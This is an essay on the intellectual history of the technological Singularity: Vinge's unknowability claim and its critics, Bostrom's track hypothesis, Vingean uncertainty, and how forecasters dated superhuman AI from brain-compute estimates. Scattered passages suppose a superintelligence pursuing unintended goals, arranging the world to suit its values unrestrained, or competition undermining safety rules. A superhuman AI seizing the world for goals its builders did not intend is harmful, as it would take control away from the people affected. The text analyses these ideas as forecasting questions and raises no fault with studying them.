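Vinge thought people might understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands its owner. Slowing the owner down wouldn't help, because a goldfish could watch for a lifetime without grasping the idea of a mortgage. Vinge expected superhuman minds to share thoughts over very fast connections, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink as the work required.

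Vinge described a world of this kind in a short piece for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, which he later attached to his replies to critics. It contains billions of connected reasoning systems, many of them superhuman. A very large mind can form to work on one difficult problem and then break up into smaller minds, some perhaps of human size. Competition is rarely a matter of life and death, because the losers go on taking part. Vinge modeled this world on bacteria, which exchange genes across a very broad range of types, and on business corporations, whose knowledge can outlive them. He called the result one "possible flavor of unknowability".

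The piece is short and isn't hard to understand, which counts against the analogy, since a goldfish can't describe human life even vaguely. But the piece also shows which predictions would be hard to make. Forecasts about how many people will be alive, who will own what, or who will win a contest all assume that minds are separate and will stay that way. In Vinge's world, those questions might have no clear answers.

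The analogy was heavily criticised in a colloquium organised by Hanson, who invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did so, and Vinge responded. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in using technology to extend human abilities. Vinge noticed that the criticism was unusual, because most people he had spoken to doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. The commentators mostly accepted that someone could, but doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

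Hanson himself objected that minds do not form a ladder on which each creature baffles those some way below it. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have a general language and can reason about minds very different from their own. Hanson compared this to the difference between general and restricted systems in computer science. A very simple computer program can handle almost any idea if someone explains it in enough detail, and a group of people can manage an aircraft factory that no single member understands. He therefore expected an ordinary "fog of possibilities" that thickens further into the future, not a point beyond which nothing can be foreseen.

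Damien Sullivan, another commentator, went further and argued that many people can act as universal computers, meaning machines that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A superhuman mind would then differ from a person as a new computer differs from an old one, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Sullivan allowed that some ideas might be too big for a human memory, and that he might never find out if he was wrong.

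Sullivan's argument is too weak to support forecasting. If a superhuman mind performed a quadrillion operations a second, a person checking one operation a second with a pencil would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its thought. The person could also follow every step without understanding why the machine took it. Hanson's version is better because an explanation can leave out most of the steps. Physicists can explain quantum computers to students in a few months, although working out the ideas took much longer. But an explanation usually comes after the discovery, so people might understand a superhuman invention well a year after it appeared without having had any chance of predicting it.

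Hal Finney, who defended Vinge on the question of speed, thought a fairer version of the insect analogy would start from what an insect can do. He doubted that insects understand anything in the human sense, so their failure to understand people proves little. But a butterfly has a rough working model of its surroundings, in which flowers are food and large moving animals are dangerous. When it flies away from a child with a net, its model of human beings has worked well enough. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches even thrive around people. Finney concluded that people might predict a few simple and useful things about superhuman minds while having almost no idea of their mental life.

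The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it sound. The butterfly's reactions evolved over millions of years in a world full of large animals, and they work on people only as long as people behave like other large animals. Those reactions don't protect it from insecticide or a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Lice and cockroaches are also insects that did well, and a fair count would include the species that people have driven to extinction. When people meet a superhuman mind for the first time, neither evolution nor experience will have prepared them.

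### Physical limits, competition and the builders' values

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who also commented, thought the dispute needed a definition of prediction. He argued that predicting something means giving different possible futures unequal probabilities. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this standard, a forecaster who rules out even one possible future has made a prediction, even if she can't say what will happen instead.

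Physics and computer science already set some limits that would apply to a superintelligence too. Nielsen thought it very likely that no technology could send a signal faster than light, because such a signal would make it possible to send messages into the past. In 1982 two groups of researchers found that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. They used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, which suggests that people could find more such limits without waiting for new physics. Nielsen also mentioned a problem, Succinct Circuit Value, that no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently.

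Vinge agreed that these were good examples. He had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. Both men were now discussing what superhuman minds could do, which would be impossible if strong unknowability were true. But Nielsen admitted that the limits he had identified were not the most interesting ones. He wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and noted that such forecasts are hard enough in our own society.

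Bostrom tried to show that some of a superintelligence's behaviour could be predicted. His example was a superintelligence spreading through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. This prediction combines a physical limit with a guess about motives, since more territory and energy would help with almost any project. He used it to argue against Vinge's suggestion that people see no sign of alien civilisations because the aliens have become too strange to interact with. Bostrom also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable, just as an economist can predict that a firm won't keep selling below cost indefinitely without knowing what the firm makes. However, he suspected there might be only one superintelligence.

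His most ambitious proposal, the track hypothesis, applies even to a single superintelligence. It has four steps:

1. People will build the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
2. Greater intelligence gives it no reason to change its most basic values.
3. Its technology will allow it to arrange the world to suit those values.
4. The world will therefore settle into whatever state contains the most of what the superintelligence values.

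A forecaster who knew the builders' values would then know roughly where history was going. Bostrom thought there might be only a fairly small number of plausible values, and therefore of outcomes. He distinguished predicting an outcome from being able to imagine it. If a superintelligence maximised pleasure, for instance, people might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine how it would feel to live in it. They could still predict that matter would end up in that arrangement.

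The argument depends on its first step. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but said that this would take a serious mistake. If people do make such a mistake, the list of possible destinations is no longer short, because it includes the outcome of every goal that somebody might give a machine by accident. To illustrate the second step, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought such a mind was implausible only in that it was hard to see why anyone would build it. The track hypothesis is therefore best read as a conditional forecast. People could say a good deal about the outcome if they knew a superintelligence's final goal and it had no rivals strong enough to stop it, but the hypothesis doesn't specify what that goal will be.

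Yudkowsky, then very young, argued more fiercely than Vinge did that life after the Singularity is unknowable. He argued that people picture it by changing one thing about the present world. Everything they leave unchanged, he said, depends on evolution, on physics at the scale of everyday objects, or on how mortals with conflicting interests bargain, and he expected none of these to last. He therefore proposed accepting an argument about the world after superintelligence only if someone could program it into an AI that starts with no human assumptions.

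The test is a good one and rules out most casual forecasts. A prediction about wages or marriage after the Singularity fails because it assumes that workers and couples will still exist. Nielsen's limits pass, and so does much of the track hypothesis, which assumes only a goal and the power to achieve it. But Yudkowsky also predicted that human bodies, society and civilisation would disappear, which is a very large claim about a world where, by his own account, almost nothing we take for granted would hold.

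### How far Vinge retreated

Several people worried more about how the claim of unknowability affected discussion than about whether it was true. A year before the colloquium, Bostrom (1997) complained in a mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, that people used the idea as an excuse to close their minds. He mentioned that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had given a similar warning in an after-dinner speech. Sandberg compared "we cannot predict anything" to a believer's "it is the will of God", because both end inquiry. Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans told people off for even trying to analyse the period after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them.

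Bostrom also argued that if nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know which present choices would make it better, and so nobody has a reason to try. Accepting strong unknowability therefore means giving up a lot, but the claim could still be true, because the future could be both extremely important and impossible to influence on purpose.

Vinge said that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and wrote that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be a matter of life and death. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that human-level cognition is enough to understand higher levels in some general way. His intuition still favored the strong version of the claim that superintelligence limits prediction, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

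He explained the level-headed view with an analogy to human thought. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in the brain, and people already rely on processes they cannot observe, including creative ones. A superhuman's conscious mind might be no deeper than a human's but base its decisions on vastly better unconscious work. It would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might find its reasons and purposes familiar even though they could not reproduce the work behind its ideas.

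Vinge would defend only the milder claim in his definition, "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson found this hard to object to, and said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". A week later Vinge restated his position for the mailing list and stressed that it left the form of the post-human world completely open. Hanson then gave up on the debate. As far as he could see, "singularity" now meant only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

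Vinge's milder claim could be proved wrong, for example if engineers continued to understand each new superhuman invention about as quickly as they now understand one another's. But Hanson's frustration is understandable, because Vinge never said how anyone would measure understanding. Vinge also continued to use the stronger word. *Vernor Vinge*, Brand's summary of a later talk for the Long Now Foundation, reports that Vinge still thought a Singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome, and that its far side would be "unknowable". *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, by More, reproduces a passage in which Vinge said less dramatically that the human race would "no longer be at center stage".

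### Predicting the win without the moves

Chess provides the best argument that forecasters need to be as smart as the agents they forecast. As Yudkowsky presented it in his account of the Event Horizon school, you can't know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, will move unless you play at its level. The reasoning is sound, though limited. If an amateur could always predict Deep Blue's next move, she could use those predictions to play as well as Deep Blue. Since she doesn't play that well, there must be many moves she can't predict.

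The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, an online reference work, uses Deep Blue to explain Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting a program's actions and predicting their outcome. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker chess players than their machine, so they could not predict its exact moves. But because they knew it would play to win, they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer becomes less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome as the program becomes more intelligent.

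Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asked what it can mean to believe that Kasparov is a brilliant player when you can't predict his moves. He imagined Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player who tried to guess the next move would choose whatever looked best to her, so she would make the same guess for both men. Her guesses seem to give her no reason to call either man stronger, but she still expects the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won.

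Being unable to predict the moves is not enough to produce this kind of confidence. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* compares a strong player with one who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. Their individual moves may be equally hard to predict, but someone facing the random player is unsure who will win, while someone facing the strong player can be almost certain of losing. A player rated 1,200 Elo points above an opponent is favored to win by about a thousand to one, even if the opponent never predicts a good move.

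When LessWrong reran Yudkowsky's essay, in *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a reader objected that coins fit the same description without being intelligent. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but a thousand tosses will almost always give between 450 and 550 heads. A forecaster can predict this without knowing about any goal, because nearly all possible sequences of tosses are about half heads. Hardly any random sequence of chess moves would beat Kasparov, so the forecaster expects Deep Blue to win only because it is trying to win. If the programmers had told it to lose as quickly as possible, the forecaster would have predicted the opposite result from the same computing power.

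The distinction shows that people can predict something useful about a smarter agent, but it relies on two features of chess. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it, and a chess game has only three possible results. If a sufficiently capable superintelligence has the goal of curing a disease, people can predict that the disease will disappear. They can't tell what else will happen, since a method that works perfectly might also be very expensive, or might change society in ways that nobody mentioned when they set the goal. If they don't know the goal, they can predict only that the machine will probably achieve it, which is useful as a warning but doesn't describe the future.

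### What is left of the claim

The strong claim that a world with superintelligence would be unknowable is very hard to defend. Physical limits would still apply to a superintelligence, people could infer something about the outcome from its goals, and supporters of the claim have kept making predictions about that world. Vinge's milder claim is still defensible if superhuman minds do most of the inventing. People could then no longer predict which inventions would come next, and sometimes could not explain them afterwards. Institutions would also be harder to predict, because they depend on who has power and what the powerful want.

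How far ahead a forecaster can see depends on the question. A forecaster can be confident about the speed of light on any date, rather unsure about the economy two years after a hard takeoff, and completely unable to describe the machines of the following month. Most people care more about whether they and their children would be alive and free, which probably depends on the goals of the new minds and on whether anyone could restrain them. If those goals are known, Bostrom's tracks and Yudkowsky's chess analogy give some guidance. If they are not, this question is also beyond the horizon, and Vinge was, for practical purposes, nearly right that the future after superintelligence cannot be predicted.

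### Dating an event that nobody can see past

In *Excerpts from The Spike*, taken from Broderick's book about the Singularity, Vinge tells an audience that some fans have formed a "2014 Club", then jokingly narrows the date to 13 May 2014. He is much less exact about what would follow, supposing that someone might look out to the west and say, "I don't remember a mountain range out there."

It is possible to predict when an event will happen without knowing anything about what will follow it. A midwife can predict a birth to within a few weeks because the pregnancy is already under way and resembles many earlier ones, but can't predict the child's career, which depends on decades that haven't happened. Similarly, the arrival of superhuman intelligence depends on research, money, computers and political decisions that come before it, all of which are human affairs that people can try to forecast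 by ordinary means.

The definition does affect how the Singularity can be dated, however. Dan Clemmensen, another member of the mailing list, used "Singularity" for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that this point would differ for every observer at every moment, and would not occur at all for someone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction about later events. He suggested calling it "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the change itself. Under Clemmensen's definition, any date for the Singularity would apply only to a particular observer and would move as people learned more. One participant in the 1998 discussion concluded that the Singularity would always lie in the future, since people who become more intelligent can also predict further ahead.

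Vinge accepted that a person who grew into something superhuman would experience a horizon rather than a singularity. He still preferred his own word, partly because he doubted that the result would be the same person. A child grows from an embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo has merely widened its view. Vinge's usual definition, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, is also more practical for anyone who wants a date, because it describes an event in the world, even if people might argue about which year it happened.

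Forecasting the date becomes harder once AI systems start to speed up research. Suppose that 20 years of work at today's pace remain before superhuman AI. If AI doubles the pace after year 5, superhuman AI arrives after 12.5 years instead of 20. If AI makes research ten times as fast, it arrives after 6.5 years if the speed-up begins after year 5, and after 11 years if it begins after year 10. The same amount of work can therefore give dates more than 13 years apart, depending on how large the speed-up is and when it begins.

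A large speed-up also makes some mistakes less important. If 30 years of work remain instead of the 20 the forecaster estimated, superhuman AI arrives ten years later than she expected without a speed-up, but only one year later with a tenfold speed-up from year 5. So if AI greatly accelerates research, a forecaster gains less from estimating the total amount of work correctly and more from knowing when the acceleration will begin and how large it will be. She can't determine either from a trend that ended before the acceleration started.

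The conflict that Yudkowsky saw between the strong forms of the three schools affects predictions of the date. Someone who believes that progress follows smooth curves and that nobody can see past superintelligence can consistently extrapolate the curve up to superintelligence and stop there. An intelligence explosion is harder to reconcile with smooth curves. If progress leaves the old curve only after superhuman AI exists, the curve can still be used to predict when it will arrive. But if weaker AI systems have already begun to speed up research, progress leaves the curve before superhuman AI arrives, so the curve no longer gives the right date.

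## Who placed the Singularity between 2020 and 2040?

No well-known forecaster seems to have given exactly 2020 to 2040 as a range. The forecasts begin and end in different years and concern different events, and some describe possibilities rather than predictions. The window is where many of these ranges overlap.

### What the forecasters wrote

Vinge named calendar years because the deadline in a prediction like "within thirty years" moves each time someone repeats it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge first wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive during the next thirty years, which means by 2023, and then added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Only the last ten years of that range, 2020 to 2030, are inside the 2020 to 2040 window.

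In comments from 2003, which *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) prints alongside the essay, Vinge still thought the range reasonable. He also named what he considered the strongest argument against a Singularity, which is that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. He did not change his dates to allow for this. The two comments fit together best if the range is conditional, so that the Singularity comes by about 2030 if it comes at all. Otherwise they conflict, because someone who thought there was, for example, a 40 per cent chance of it never happening could not also be surprised to reach 2031 without one.

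Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set out the case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. In a postscript ten years later, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since someone could also make a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

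AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* summarises 21 analyses from 1970 to 2015, including many of the other forecasts. A companion page, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, covers Kurzweil's two dates. The online discussion *Just 50 years?* covers the dates given by Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event dated | Date or range | Stated confidence | Main reason |
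|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 and 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine (1965), human-level AI or similar (1970) | Within the twentieth century (1965); 1993, give or take a decade (1970) | "More probable than not" (1965) | Cheap, fast components, or an understanding of language (1970) |
| Moravec | 1978 | Machines that think as well as people | From about 1988 | Only if software kept pace | Hardware |
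| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | Would be surprised by a date outside it | Hardware |
| Yudkowsky | 1998 | The Singularity | 2005 to 2030 | A guess | None given with the guess |
| Broderick | 1998 | The Singularity | Around 2050, perhaps as early as 2020 | The opinion of "a number of scientists" | The exponential curve of technology |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Under 50 per cent, as he clarified in 2008 | Hardware and progress in neuroscience |
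| Kurzweil | 2005 | A machine that passes a Turing test; the Singularity | 2029; around 2045 | Made a bet about his forecast | Mostly hardware |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2028 on average, 2025 most likely | A spread of probabilities | Progress in neuroscience and AI |
| Moravec | 2009 | AI that rivals human intelligence | Well before 2050 | No probability given | Hardware and comparison with animal brains |

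Several entries are less definite than they look. Yudkowsky said in 1998 that he did not know when the Singularity would happen, and that Vinge's range was "exactly my own guess". He also had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he called that a target date, not a prediction. Broderick was reporting what scientists expected, and added that estimates of the date remained elusive.

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. He expected the Singularity around 2045, when machine computation would have grown enough to disrupt human society profoundly. Only the Turing test date falls between 2020 and 2040, so anyone who says Kurzweil put the Singularity in that window has confused the two events.

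Legg gave more than one year because he had a probability distribution in mind. He thought 2025 was the most likely year, but the average of his distribution was 2028. An average later than the most likely year usually means the distribution has a long tail of later dates. In such a forecast, human-level AI can't arrive much before the most likely year, because that year is already close to the present, but it could arrive much later.

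Qualifications like these tend to disappear when other people collect the forecasts. The predicted-year column in the wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* reduces Good's "more probable than not, within the twentieth century" to 2000. The wiki also gives 2010 for a forecast that Moravec made in 1988. Together with his two forecasts in the table, this shows that his predicted date moved from about 1988 to 2010 and then to some time before 2050.

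### Was there a consensus?

*The Socio-technological Singularity*, which F. Heylighen wrote for Principia Cybernetica Web in 1997 and revised in 2002, comes closest to stating the window. According to Heylighen, several trends were accelerating towards infinite speed in the first half of the twenty-first century, and he expected a fundamental transition around then. He also reported Vinge's range as 2010 to 2040, although Vinge's own essay gives 2005 to 2030. Heylighen did not present any of these dates as agreed, and he thought it made little sense to argue over whether the Singularity would come in 2029 or 2035, because the answer depends on the choice of variable and how far back the data go.

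Other writers at the time described open disagreement about the date. In February 2001 the futurist John Smart published an introduction to the Singularity that placed it "some 20 to 140 years from now", or between 2021 and 2141, depending on whom the reader agreed with. The 2020 to 2040 window covers only about a sixth of that range, and Smart was describing the views of people who already took the idea seriously.

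The list from AI Impacts allows a rough count. Of its 21 analyses, eight give a central date inside the window or at its edge:

- Yudkowsky, in a 1996 calculation, got 2021.
- Legg and Kurzweil gave 2028 and 2029 for human-level AI.
- Eder, in a 1993 message about the Singularity, argued for 2035.
- Waltz, writing in 1988, expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years, which makes 2037.
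- Hutter, in 2012, used a date not much later than the 2030s.
- Drum, in 2013, argued for around 2040.
- Sutton, in 2015, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040.

The remaining 13 are spread widely. Peter Voss said in 2007 that human-level AI was less than ten years away and probably less than five. In 1985 Solomonoff allowed one to fifty years for a general theory of intelligence and another ten or fifteen for a machine near human level in some professions, which gives a range of 1996 to 2050. Fallenstein and Mennen suggested a statistical method in 2013 that gave a median of about sixty years until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent. Muehlhauser argued mainly, in the same year, that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

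Eight out of 21 is a cluster but not a consensus, and the list leaves out some of the people most likely to disagree. To qualify, an analysis had to say when human-level AI would exist and give substantial reasons, and AI Impacts excluded arguments that AI is impossible. Researchers who think the question is premature seldom write papers defending a date, so a collection of dated forecasts will overrepresent people who expect human-level AI fairly soon. Surveys reach some of the researchers who would never write such a paper, but they have other problems.

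More people agreed on a weaker claim, that the Singularity is likely enough to arrive within the window to be taken seriously. A commenter in the discussion of Legg's forecast argued that even someone whose median date is 2050 should give a large probability to the next fifteen years, because very early and very late dates are both plausible. Similarly, Bostrom thought in 2008 that superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not, but that people should still take the possibility seriously.

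### How independent were the forecasts?

When several people predict the same date, their forecasts support each other if they used different methods, but agreement from a shared method shows little more than that they can all do the same calculation.

Most of them did use the same method. Among the eight analyses with dates in or near the window, AI Impacts attributes seven at least partly to hardware, with Legg's as the exception. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found versions of a single argument in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge:

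1. Computers more powerful than a human brain will become cheap within the next several decades.
2. Once they are cheap, someone will probably write software with broadly human-level abilities within two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

The conclusion, 2060, is twenty years after the window ends. To get 2040 instead, a forecaster has to assume that the hardware will be ready sooner or that the software will follow more quickly.

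The writers differed most about the software, for which they had the least evidence. In 1978, Moravec made his date conditional on software keeping up. Waltz allowed perhaps twenty years after the hardware was ready, while Sutton gave a one-in-two chance that ten would be enough. Hutter believed that software would not lag far behind. Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, but called this "a wild guess". Kurzweil thought that the understanding needed for the software was growing exponentially. Such assumptions could move a forecast by ten or twenty years, even if the hardware date stayed the same.

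The writers also knew one another's work. Vinge cited Good and Moravec in 1993, and ten years later he directed readers to newer books by Moravec and Kurzweil. Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's processing power from Moravec, and he thanked Hanson, Finney and Sandberg for their suggestions. Yudkowsky wrote that reading Vinge's novella *True Names* had shown him how he would spend the rest of his life. Smart's introduction links to Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Heylighen and Hanson's colloquium. He estimated that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea by 2001.

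Averaging forecasts can help much less when the forecasters share a method. Suppose ten forecasters each typically miss the true date by 15 years. If their errors are unrelated, many cancel out, and the average of the ten forecasts typically misses by 15/√10, or about five years. Now suppose each error has two parts, a shared one of 12 years that comes from the common hardware argument and an individual one of 9 years. Unrelated errors combine through their squares, and 12² + 9² = 15², so each forecaster is as accurate as before. But averaging reduces only the individual part, so the average of the ten now misses by about 12 years, which is hardly better than a single forecast.

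The forecasters could be right even though they read the same books. Astronomers who predict the same eclipse also use the same theory, but they have tested it on thousands of eclipses. Nobody had observed how long software takes to catch up after a computer reaches the power of a human brain. The forecasters' agreement is therefore about as strong as evidence as the hardware argument itself.

Legg's forecast is better evidence of independent agreement, because he looked at what researchers in neuroscience and AI had achieved and what remained to be done. Eder's is partly independent too, because besides the hardware trend he used the growth of the human population, which followed a hyperbolic curve that pointed to a singularity at about the same date. Population growth has little to do with computer chips, but using a hyperbolic curve to forecast a date needs to be justified separately.

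### Several routes to the same event

Vinge argued that science could reach superhuman intelligence by any of four routes (computers, networks, links between people and machines, or biology), and he gave this as another reason for confidence that it would happen. It is one of his two arguments that don't depend on extending a curve.

The argument is strongest if the routes are independent. For example, if each of four independent routes has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent.

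Vinge's own account undermines the assumption that the routes are independent. He wrote in 1993 that three of them depend on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that the biological one does too, indirectly. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that hardware improves enough, and that each route then has a 60 per cent chance of success. Each route alone still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 76 per cent to 49 per cent, and adding more routes could never raise it above 50 per cent.

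The argument is stronger in one respect than Vinge made it, because the two problems he thought might prevent a Singularity do not rule out improving people. He accepted that there might never be a Singularity if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right that machines cannot have minds. He thought the same was true if single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, since the computers of 1992 might then have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But a person with a better brain, or with a very good connection to a computer, already has a mind and does not need a machine that matches one.

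Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems, so building on a human mind should be easier than understanding one and then constructing a copy. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. In his 2003 notes, he added that Good had anticipated a partnership between people and machines as a possible step towards the ultraintelligent machine.

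Having several routes supports the claim that superhuman intelligence will exist eventually, because if one is blocked, people can try another, and they have centuries to do so. It is much weaker evidence that superhuman intelligence will exist by 2040, because Vinge didn't date the routes separately and his examples suggest that some would be slow. He wrote that a direct link to the brain carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims, but such a link would restore a lost ability rather than create a superhuman one. For faster links, he suggested connecting animal brains to computers as they developed in the embryo, and he expected no success in amplifying intelligence in the first years of this research. Even if biologists already knew how to produce a superhuman child, one born in 2026 would be only 14 in 2040.

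The extra routes also make the event harder to date. If a scientist with a computer counts as a superhuman intelligence once the pair can do what no unaided person could, the Singularity may have happened decades ago. But if the pair must be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, ordinary improvements in software and networks may never be enough. Nobody has a test for whether a network has "woken up", and in 2003 Vinge wondered whether a combination of people and machines would be self-aware. Most later forecasters avoided these problems by dating only human-level AI, but they could then no longer use the other three routes to support their dates.

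### Competition

Vinge's other argument is that nobody could stop the Singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue. Each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He argued that competition would also undermine safety rules, because rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous kind.

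Bostrom argued more carefully that every step towards superintelligence brings its own benefits, such as better software, better medicines and relief from boring or dangerous work, and that there is no natural point for opponents to call a halt. He thought these incentives would easily overcome resistance until machines reached human level, after which he could imagine strong political opposition. He expected people to build the machines if they could guarantee safety, and probably even if they couldn't, because a worldwide ban would be too hard to agree and enforce.

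Both men were making a claim about how societies treat powerful technology, not about computers. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this is true of most prominent debates about the future of AI. They think the participants disagree less about the technology itself than about the history and future of technological change, which is a subjective and philosophical matter. If they are right, better data on chips or algorithms will not settle whether Vinge's argument is sound. The relevant evidence would be how often rivals have held back when each stood to gain by going ahead.

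AI's history is a partial counterexample. Bostrom quotes Moravec's explanation of why AI research stagnated for decades. In the mid-1960s American defence money gave researchers access to computers worth $10 million. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of the decade. Computers became cheaper at about the same rate as budgets shrank, so the computing power available to AI programs hardly changed. The economic and military rewards that Vinge described were as large in principle then as later, but funders did not believe they were within reach, and competition drives research only when the competitors expect it to succeed.

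Competition can bring the date forward when the competitors expect the Singularity. Bostrom estimated that AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years after the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer was built to get their own, and less if funders appreciated what human-level AI could do. Competition could therefore save at most ten years, and only in getting the hardware. Money can also pay for more researchers, but neither Bostrom nor Vinge estimated how much sooner they would solve the software problem.

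Vinge concluded that if the Singularity can happen, it will. This leaves open whether it can happen, and does not specify when. A treaty that held for ten years before someone broke it could delay the Singularity from 2035 to 2045 without contradicting his argument.

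## How are dates derived from the computing power of the brain?

Most of the forecasters who chose a date in or near the 2020 to 2040 window started from computer hardware. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the human brain performs each second.
2. Project when a computer at some chosen price will perform as many, which gives the date of hardware parity.
3. Add time for people to develop the software.
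4. Read off the year.

Step 2 calculates how long computers will take to match the brain's computing power. If they must become *F* times more powerful, and their power doubles every *D* years, they will take *D* × log₂*F* years. Each factor of ten takes about 3.3 doublings, or five years if power doubles every 18 months. A forecaster who underestimates the brain's power tenfold therefore gets a date only five years too early. But published estimates of that power differ by a factor of up to ten million, which moves the date by up to about 35 years.

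### Counting the operations in a brain

Moravec began estimating the brain's power in the early 1970s, when his computer proved far too slow for stereoscopic vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about a trillion (10¹²) a second. The computers AI researchers used at the time performed about a million. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that such machines were already fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

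By the mid-1980s Moravec had switched to basing his estimate on the retina, because engineers could write programs that do part of its job. Moravec (1998) gives the calculation. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points of an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later changed to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

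The weak point is the scaling, which assumes that the rest of the brain is like the retina. Bostrom saw no reason to think that this made the estimate too low. He expected the cortex to contain more redundancy than the retina, because evolution has probably optimised simple tasks like edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought. In a 2005 postscript, he added that programs replicating the early stages of hearing also implied about 10¹⁴. Both estimates are based on the senses, so they don't show how much computing power planning or language requires.

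Bostrom got his upper figure by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. This is a thousand times Moravec's figure, and the difference depends on whether a program must simulate every neuron or can replace each group of 1,000 neurons with something simpler that does the same work. Bostrom expected such shortcuts to exist, but he noted that if researchers can find them only by studying a complete artificial brain, the shortcuts will come too late to help build the first one.

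In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that a simulation reproducing what each region of the brain does would need 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that one also reproducing the important details of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹. For the larger figure he assumed fewer connections than Bostrom had assumed, but a thousand calculations for each signal. In 2005 Bostrom reached a similar figure, about 2 × 10¹⁹, for simulating a whole brain at the level of detail planned for Blue Brain, a Swiss project to model part of the cortex.

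These writers broadly agreed about the anatomy but disagreed about how much of it matters to thought. Counting neurons more carefully could not settle the disagreement.

### From an estimate to a year

| Estimate | Operations a second | Machine | Date of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo | About ten years later |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
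| Moravec, 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10¹⁴ | The fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | The fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of computing | Around 2023 |

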